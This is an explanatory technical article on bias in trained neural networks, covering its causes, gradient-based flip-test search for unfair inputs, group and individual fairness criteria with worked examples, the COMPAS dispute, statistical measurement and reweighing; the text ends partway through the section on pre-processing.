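# Detecting and preventing bias in trained neural networks, with gradient-based search for unfair inputs

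## How a trained network comes to be biased

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer model treats people based on their sex, race, age or a similar characteristic. In neural networks it usually comes from training, when an optimisation procedure fits the network's decision rule to records of past cases and their outcomes. Anything unfair or lopsided in those records, or in the fitting itself, can end up in the rule. This can happen without the developers intending it, and they cannot spot it by reading the finished network, because the network is a long list of numbers.

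A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not by itself change a decision. The protected attributes depend on the application, and someone has to list them in advance. A proxy is an unprotected input that carries information about a protected attribute. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of an address, which can reveal a good deal about ethnicity.

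Much of the research on this problem uses one small dataset, called Adult or Census Income. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). It holds about 50,000 records from the US census, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses 32,561 training records with 13 attributes each, including age, race and sex. The income threshold was high for its time. *Retiring Adult* (2021) puts $50,000 at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women, so the data contain few high earners from either group. This is one of several oddities that weaken Adult as a benchmark.

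### What training does

A classifier network takes a record, written as a list of numbers x, and returns a label such as "above $50,000". In a feedforward network the numbers pass through successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and applies a simple fixed function to the result. The last layer gives a probability for each label, and the network returns the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights in all these sums, together written θ.

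The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a single record the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. That comes to about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The training loss is the average over all n records, where yᵢ is the label of record i and ℓ is the loss on one record:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

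Training starts from random weights. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01. The training program repeats the step thousands of times. L has no term for fairness. The procedure treats the labels as correct, whatever they record, and gives each person equal weight, so a group's influence on the average depends heavily on its share of the rows.

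### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can record past discrimination, as when a hiring model learns from supervisors' ratings that were influenced by race or sex. It can also measure something other than what the user cares about. The best-documented case of this second problem is a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for an extra-care programme, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer score by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below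 it until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developers built the score to predict medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to accessing care and the way patients and doctors deal with each other as reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. Better optimisation would not fix this in a neural network or any other model, because a lower loss only means a closer fit to the wrong quantity.

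Changing the label reduced the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

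Later work suggests that checking a label can require little data, provided that someone has recorded a better label to compare it with. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the cost label with a diagnostic method called AEquity. It reports that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of three candidate labels.

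### Groups with few examples

A network can become biased even when the labels are sound, if one group is small. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the average loss into the majority's part and the minority's part, L = L₁ + L₀. When the minority is a few per cent of the rows, L₀ is usually a small part of the total, and a network can reach a low loss while getting most of the minority wrong. A set of weights is "stereotypical" if it is a solution for L₁ alone, which leaves out the minority's data. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, every solution for the full loss has a stereotypical solution within a distance of 4τ/δ, where τ bounds the slope and curvature of the minority's loss and δ is a lower bound on the curvature of the majority's loss near its solutions. With strong imbalance τ is tiny, so the two solutions are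 very close, and a developer who looks only at the total loss will struggle to tell which one training has reached.

The standard real-world case is facial analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by sex and skin type, and ran them through three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. The error rates, in per cent, were:

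| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

MIT News reported that two of the systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest of the six skin types, which is close to guessing. Photo quality does not account for the gap. The error rate for darker-skinned women was still between 23.8% and 36.0% among the South African members alone, whose pictures were consistent in pose and lighting.

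The claim that scarce training data caused these errors is a reasonable inference, but the companies did not disclose what they had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru did show that the field's own benchmarks were lopsided. In IJB-A, a US government face dataset, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. Scarcity alone does not easily explain the Face++ results, however, because darker men were its best-classified group. A follow-up, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), investigated the cause, and *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) summarises its conclusion as being that skin type itself has a minimal effect. This is consistent with a possibility Buolamwini and Gebru had raised, that darker skin is associated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender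 that were rare in the training data. If so, the systems still had too few examples, but of those shapes or styles rather than of darker skin.

### Proxies that survive deletion

Deleting the protected column doesn't necessarily prevent bias, because other columns can be correlated with it. The developers of the hospital risk score excluded race from the inputs but included insurance type, diagnoses, medications and detailed past costs. Since equally sick Black and White patients differ in past costs, a model could still score them differently. The Adult dataset reveals sex more directly. Its column for a person's relationship within the household includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a network can infer the sex of most married people without the sex column.

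Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use arrests to explain when such an input does harm. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. This assumes that policing raises the chance of arrest while the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. A model that predicts future arrests will still rate that person as higher risk, which is correct as a prediction of arrest. Where police concentrate on Black neighbourhoods, the address becomes a proxy for race, even if race itself is left out of the model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who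 delivered drugs than for white people who did.

Researchers have proposed leaving out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates in one direction with the recorded label and in the opposite direction with the outcome that matters. Nobody can observe the second correlation when the true outcome is unrecorded, so for 25,918 felony arrests in one US county they had to simulate reoffending under a range of assumptions. Whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped depended on those assumptions.

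Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released to train two models to predict cost. One model used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health. At every programme size, the smaller model would have enrolled more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Removing inputs can therefore make a cost model better at identifying patients with high future health needs. The smaller model lacked past spending as well as race, sex and age, so the comparison does not show how much each removal contributed.

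### Training that amplifies an imbalance

The three routes described so far pass defects in the data on to the network. Training can also make those defects larger. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English language learners, defines bias amplification as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labelled data, so a positive value means the model widened the gap.

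In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that a system trained to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it amplified the gender bias in its training data. Men were the cook in 33% of the cooking images in the training set, but in 16% of the system's predictions. The bias grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities, and by 7.2 points for activities that leaned at least 70% towards one sex in the training set.

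Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They created two artificial groups by turning some images into negatives, then varied how strongly being a negative correlated with the class the network had to predict. There was no amplification when the two were uncorrelated, but the networks consistently exaggerated a partial correlation. Amplification was heavy early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, whereas early training dampened the bias when the class was easier. Group membership was acting as a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Amplification was lowest in networks of intermediate capacity and higher in both smaller and larger ones.

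Bachoc and colleagues measured how long a network takes to learn about high-income women, who made up 3% of the training set in their experiment on the Adult dataset. A TabNet network reached 90% accuracy overall, then needed 416% more training to reach 90% on those women. Both accuracies were measured on the training data, so the result describes how fast the network learned, not how well it performs on new people. Still, a developer who stops training when overall accuracy looks good will have a network that tends to misclassify high-earning women as low earners. In the same paper's image experiments, larger networks shortened the delay, but even the largest did not remove it when the imbalance was strong.

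Newer kinds of model also show the effect. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. A shallow generator roughly kept those proportions, and deeper ones exaggerated them. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared the demographic associations of a clinical language model with those in its training text. It reports a contradiction rate of 65.6% overall and 80% for Black patients, and concludes that most of the bias came from the model rather than the text.

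There are partial theories, such as *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), which works out how the number of parameters, the imbalance between groups and label noise combine to affect bias. But *Position* (2026) argues that no one can yet predict from a dataset what bias a model will learn, which leaves fairness work to trial and error. Someone therefore has to examine the trained network, and gradients help with that too.

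### The gradient with respect to the input

Training adjusts the weights while the records stay fixed. One can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the output, or the loss, changes as each value in a record changes. These rates of change form the input gradient, which comes from the same chain rule used in training and takes about as much computation.

Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with three inputs, x₀, x₁ and x₂. The first input reaches the output y₀ along two paths, one with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with weights 1.0 and 0.2. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45, so raising x₀ by one raises y₀ by 0.45. In a real network this slope varies with the input, so a value computed at one record holds only near that record.

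The first well-known use of input gradients was to fool networks. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a normal one and yet gets a very different prediction. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes one in a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss on this record, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input, and ε sets the size of the step. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every input value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss grows by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. In a photograph with many thousands of pixels, that sum can be large even when ε is too small to see. A census record has only about a dozen values, and an attribute such as occupation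 has no values between its categories, so a search on tabular data has to move in whole steps and stay within each attribute's permitted range.

Zhang and colleagues use the input gradient to search for unfair decisions. They first change only a record's protected attribute, which is called a flip test. If the network's decision changes, the two versions form a discriminatory pair. If it doesn't, they use the gradient to choose which other attributes to adjust, and in which direction, to reach a record where the flip is more likely to change the decision. In the toy network, x₂ is the protected attribute. The search starts at [0, 1, 0], finds that x₀ has the larger gradient of the two unprotected inputs, moves to [1, 1, 0] and tries the flip again. On Adult, a successful search produces two records that match in every unprotected attribute, including occupation, education and working hours,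 but differ in sex or race and receive different decisions. Neither record has to appear in the census data.

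## Choosing a fairness criterion and measuring it

Whether a discriminatory pair shows that a network is unfair depends on the fairness criterion, and the flip test is only one option. A network that never receives sex as an input passes every flip test on sex, but it may still refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Other criteria would detect this disparity. Most of these are forms of either group fairness, which compares statistics such as error rates across groups, or individual fairness, which compares the decisions that similar people receive.

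### The group criteria in one worked example

Suppose a bank tests a network on 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. All of them received loans, so the bank knows who repaid. It checks which borrowers the network would have approved.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repaid, network approves (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Repaid, network refuses (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
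| Defaulted, network approves (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Defaulted, network refuses (true negatives) | 40 | 76 |

Each column is a confusion table, which sorts people by whether they repaid (Y = 1 if they did) and whether the network approved them (Ŷ = 1 if it did). G denotes a person's group.

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in every group:

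P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "among people with". The network approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails.

That formula ignores who repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two criteria that take it into account. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, which here is the share of good payers whom the network approves:

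P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The rate is 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B), so the network passes. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates, measured on people with Y = 0, to match. The network approves 10 of the 50 defaulters in group A (20%) and 4 of the 80 in group B (5%), so it fails equalized odds.

Predictive parity swaps the roles of decision and outcome. Among the people the network approves, the same share must repay in each group:

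P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B, again 80% in both.

Calibration applies the same idea to every value s of a score S, and not only to the people above a cut-off:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version of calibration in which the share must also equal the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. If "approve" and "refuse" are the only two scores, the bank's network has predictive parity but fails calibration, because among the people it refuses, 20% of group A repaid (10 of 50) and 5% of group B did (4 of 80).

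### Individual fairness and the flip test

All of these criteria constrain averages, so a network can satisfy any of them and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from pairs of people instead. Someone first specifies a distance d(x, y) between any two people, for example from 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the task to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. The classifier M gives each person a probability for each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair,

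D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a yes-or-no decision that is simply the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

The definition uses chances because a hard cut-off breaks the bound by giving people just above and just below it chances of 1 and 0, however alike they are. Giving everyone the same chance would satisfy the bound but make the classifier useless, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the bound. They show that a linear program can find this classifier efficiently.

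Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to the distance is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. In a hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), one component of the distance is the difference in job experience divided by the largest such difference in the dataset. This is easy to compute, but it counts an extra year the same for a beginner as for someone with twenty years' experience, and an employer would have to defend that.

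Individual fairness does not guarantee equal outcomes for groups either. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when distances are at most 1, the largest gap in approval rates that the bound permits between two groups equals the "earthmover" distance between them. This is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If the chosen distance puts most of a minority far from most of the majority, the bound permits very unequal approval rates.

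The flip test needs only the least contentious piece of a distance. It sets d = 0 for two records that agree in every unprotected attribute, and places no constraint on any other pair. For a network f with a hard cut-off, the bound then becomes

f(u, a) = f(u, a′) for all u, a and a′

where u stands for the unprotected values and a and a′ for any two values of the protected attributes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this condition anti-classification. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, list it as causal fairness. They distinguish it from counterfactual fairness, which also changes the attributes that the protected one influences and so requires a causal model of, say, how sex affects occupation.

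A single discriminatory pair violates the condition, and a tester can find one without knowing any true outcomes, so the flip test is well suited to automated search. However, it covers very few of the pairs that Dwork's definition covers. For example, it does not cover two applicants who differ in sex and by one month of work experience.

### Why the group criteria conflict

The bank's network satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity but had unequal false positive rates. Better training would not have fixed this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive outcome, and let FNR and FPR be the false negative and false positive rates. In a group of N people:

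1. The network approves Np(1 − FNR) of the Np people who are positive.
2. Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who are negative gives the false positive rate.

N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The false positive rates must therefore be 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

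The bank can close the gap in false positive rates only by giving up equal true positive rates or equal PPV. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same PPV, the network would have to approve 20% of that group's good payers instead of 80%. The bank could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 20% and keep the true positive rates equal, which would satisfy equalized odds. The network would then approve 16 defaulters in group B instead of 4, and only half of the people it approved in that group would repay.

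Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people with a negative outcome do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even coming close to all three requires the data to be close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

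*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) relaxes the demand on errors much further, requiring only that a weighted sum of the two error rates match across groups. A model can meet this requirement and remain calibrated, but the method that achieves this deliberately makes predictions worse for randomly chosen people by withholding predictive information.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds as well. A group's approval rate is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by

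(p_A − p_B) · (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the network approves good and bad payers at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same condition in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a hypothetical mortgage lender. Among its applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, but only 10% of the 2,000 young workers do. One setting of the lender's model satisfies both criteria, but it approves 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, which is no better than choosing applicants at random.

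### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The criteria above use only predictions, outcomes and group membership, so they apply whatever kind of model produces the score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the next two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 and above as "higher risk". Here a positive is a new arrest, so a false positive is a defendant who was rated higher risk but not arrested again in those two years.

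| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. It said the unequal error rates resulted from the groups' different distributions of scores and were of "no practical use to a practitioner". This argument has some merit, because a judge sees the rating but can't know whether the defendant will reoffend. ProPublica replied that the error rates look different to defendants who will not reoffend,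 because those defendants are nearly twice as likely to get the wrong label if they are Black.

Both sides had their figures roughly right. Chouldechova's identity shows that with base rates of 51% and 39%, any cut-off with equal PPVs produces unequal error rates. She also calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for White defendants, while holding PPV at the White level, would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise to about 70%.

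The gap is therefore unavoidable for a score with predictive parity, but it is still harmful. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives one penalty to people rated high risk and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties are 12 months in jail and no jail, the 21-point gap in Broward County means that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White ones.

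Besides comparing raw error rates, ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Chouldechova ran a similar regression on people who were not arrested again, and found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. These results suggest bias but don't prove it, because the regressions adjusted for only a few factors. COMPAS draws on a survey of more than 130 questions, and some of the remaining gap could come from other answers that do predict arrest.

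ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* supports its case with the incorrect claim that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It bases this claim on likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which are 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But a likelihood ratio measures how much a rating should shift the odds of reoffending, and the final odds also depend on the base rate. ProPublica's own PPVs show that 59% of White defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants.

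The dataset also contains too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had already reoffended. This wrongly kept 998 reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the PPVs are too high. The false positive rates, on which ProPublica based its main argument, are unaffected because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. Many later fairness papers use the same file as a benchmark.

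Both sides share a deeper problem because their figures count arrests rather than offences. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, every figure in the table except the share rated higher risk could be misleading.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

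A realistic network will usually fail at least one criterion, so developers should choose a fairness criterion before they measure. Otherwise they can report whichever one the network passes. The choice depends mostly on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, which kind of error harms people, and who uses the output.

Demographic parity is the only group criterion here that doesn't need outcomes, so it can be used when nobody has recorded them or when the only record is something like supervisors' biased ratings. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The four-fifths rule, a legal rule of thumb, compares the groups' selection rates as a ratio. Demographic parity ignores who is selected within each group. An employer could hire the best men and a random set of women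 at equal rates, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a model with little training data on women might do this without anyone intending it. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer doing it maliciously, by picking unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ.

Equal opportunity is a natural choice for loans, college places and other benefits whose outcomes are well recorded. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends it when false negatives are more worrying than false positives. Equalized odds makes more sense when both errors do serious harm, as in bail decisions. Hardt and colleagues argue that these criteria also encourage decision-makers to collect better data. If a bank predicts poorly for one group, its own profits fall instead of that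 group bearing the harm, and the bank needs better data to recover them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the network treats people. Suppose a bank knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to anyone with a chance of at least 50%. In a group of clear-cut cases, half the applicants have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In a group of borderline cases, the chances are 60% and 40%. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the bank approves half of each. Yet its false positive rate is 10% for the clear-cut group and 40% for the borderline group. To equalise these rates, the bank would have to go against its own best estimates of some applicants' risk. The objection is strongest when the estimates are as good as they can be. In practice, a network with little information about a group will tend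 to give its members middling scores. The resulting gap in error rates is then a sign that the network predicts poorly for that group, and better data could reduce it.

Calibration matters most when the score goes to a doctor, judge or other person who decides what to do with it. If the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups, that person has a reason to interpret it differently by group. COMPAS had this problem with sex. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, and such tools fail the flip test by design.

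Scores can easily be calibrated and still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A tester cannot detect this from the scores and outcomes alone, and must also check what information the model left out.

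Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if that helps, and applying one cut-off to everybody, instead of trying to satisfy a formal criterion. This is a reasonable default if the label measures the right thing. If it doesn't, the approach can fail badly, as with the hospital score that predicted cost and also had one cut-off for everybody. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss such label bias and say it has no easy solution. They also accept that a single cut-off may be wrong where a decision has wider effects, for example when a diverse student body benefits all students.

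The flip test suits rules that forbid an attribute from affecting how an individual is treated. It can also support a complaint about a single decision, which no group statistic can do. Group statistics can also be identical for two situations with different causes, one intuitively fair and the other not. Hardt and colleagues prove this for every criterion that uses only predictions, outcomes and group membership.

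### Measuring on held-out data

Developers should measure fairness on records that were not used in training, because a network usually does better on records it has already fitted. They should not use these test records to set the cut-off or choose between versions of the network either. If they train 20 versions and keep the one with the smallest gap on the test set, its gap will probably be larger on new people.

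The test records also have to resemble the people the network will judge, and their outcomes must have been collected in the same way for everyone. Barenstein's finding shows how a filter that looks harmless can go wrong. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so error rates from past borrowers describe only the kind of people the old procedure approved.

Every rate then needs a confidence interval. For a rate r measured on n people, the usual approximate 95% interval is

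r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

With 100 positives and a true positive rate of 65%, this comes to about ±9 points. Here n counts only the people who enter the rate, which for a true positive rate are those with a positive outcome. A group with a base rate of 20% therefore needs about 500 records to supply 100 positives. A margin of ±3 points takes about 970 positives. The gap between two groups is less certain than either rate, because the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For two groups with 100 positives each and rates near 65%, the margin on the gap is about ±13 points.

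Applied to ProPublica's counts, the formula gives a gap in false positive rates of 21.4 points, plus or minus 3.2, which chance can't explain. The gap in PPV is 3.8 points, plus or minus 3.9, which is compatible with no difference.

The formula fails for small counts and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a network makes no false negatives among 20 people, the formula gives an interval of ±0, although a network with a true error rate of 14% would also make none about one time in twenty. Exact or Wilson intervals, which most statistics packages include, handle such cases better. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, so a developer who plans to retrain the network should measure several runs that start from different random weights.

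#### Combined subgroups

Checking each protected attribute separately can miss bias against combinations of them. Suppose a network approves all older men and all younger women, but nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, it approves 50% of each sex and 50% of each age group, so it satisfies demographic parity for both sex and age. Dwork and colleagues note that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. The commercial face classifiers that made most of their errors on darker-skinned women are a real example of bias against a combination of attributes.

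Combining attributes quickly makes subgroups small. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of 250 in each, and fewer in most minority subgroups. At a base rate of 20%, a subgroup of 250 has 50 positives, so an estimated true positive rate of 65% is accurate to about ±13 percentage points.

Testing many subgroups also produces chance findings. If a network treats all 40 equally well and the tester checks each at the 95% level, about two will look different by luck. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 87%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of checks. For 40 subgroups it replaces the 1.96 in the formula with about 3.2, so ±13 points becomes ±22, and the tester will miss many real gaps. It is often better to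 choose a few subgroups in advance, each for a specific reason. Another option is to search one half of the test data freely, then check on the other half only the subgroups that looked bad. A report that gives only the gap between the best and worst of 40 subgroups will overstate the true spread, because luck partly determines which subgroups rank best and worst.

#### When nobody recorded the attribute

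Group criteria require knowing each person's group, and many organisations don't have this information. The best solution, where the law allows it, is to ask a random sample of people to state their sex, race or age for the test, and to keep the answers away from the network. The organisation can use the interval formula to calculate how large the sample has to be. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so the response rate in each group also matters.

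Someone can also add labels to an existing test set, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they classified the skin type of the politicians in their photographs. Labels from an official or an annotator may not match how people describe themselves. ProPublica, for instance, had to rely on the racial categories the sheriff's office recorded.

A cheaper method is to infer the group from other data, such as surname and address, but errors in the inference can make a gap look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and the inference is right 80% of the time in both, regardless of the network's decision, then 20% of the people in each inferred group belong to the other group, and a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12. If the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap can be too large instead. This happens when the inference recognises Black people mainly in segregated,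 poor neighbourhoods and the network refuses people from those neighbourhoods more often. A tester can check for this by asking a small sample of people which group they belong to and measuring how often the inference is wrong, separately for people the network approved and people it refused.

A flip test doesn't solve the problem, because a network without a race column has no race value to flip. The tester can change a suspected proxy such as the postcode, but then has to judge how much of the resulting difference reflects race and how much reflects legitimate factors.

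## Preventing bias through data, training penalties and decision thresholds

A developer who has measured a gap between groups can try to close it by changing the training data, the training procedure, or the rule that turns the network's scores into decisions. Researchers call these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Most of the methods are designed to meet a group criterion, and they rely on the label measuring the right thing. If it doesn't, as with cost in the hospital score, the developer should replace the label first.

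### Reweighing and resampling

In the Adult data, the share of high earners is 19.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe several ways to remove such a gap before training. One is reweighing, which gives each record a weight that depends on its protected attribute a and its label y:

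w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would combine a and y if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Suppose 30% of training records belong to women, 25% of all records have a positive label, and 3% belong to women with a positive label. If sex and label were unrelated, 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the records would belong to women with a positive label. Each record that does belong to a woman with a positive label therefore gets a weight of 7.5/3 = 2.5.

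| | Records | Share if unrelated | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, positive | 30 | 7.5% | 2.50 | 75 |
| Women, negative | 270 | 22.5% | 0.83 | 225 |
| Men, positive | 220 | 17.5% | 0.80 | 175 |
| Men, negative | 480 | 52.5% | 1.09 | 525 |

10% of the women and 31% of the men have a positive label, and weighting the records brings both shares to 25%. The training program multiplies each record's loss by its weight, so an error on a woman with a positive label counts 2.5 times as much as it would without weighting.

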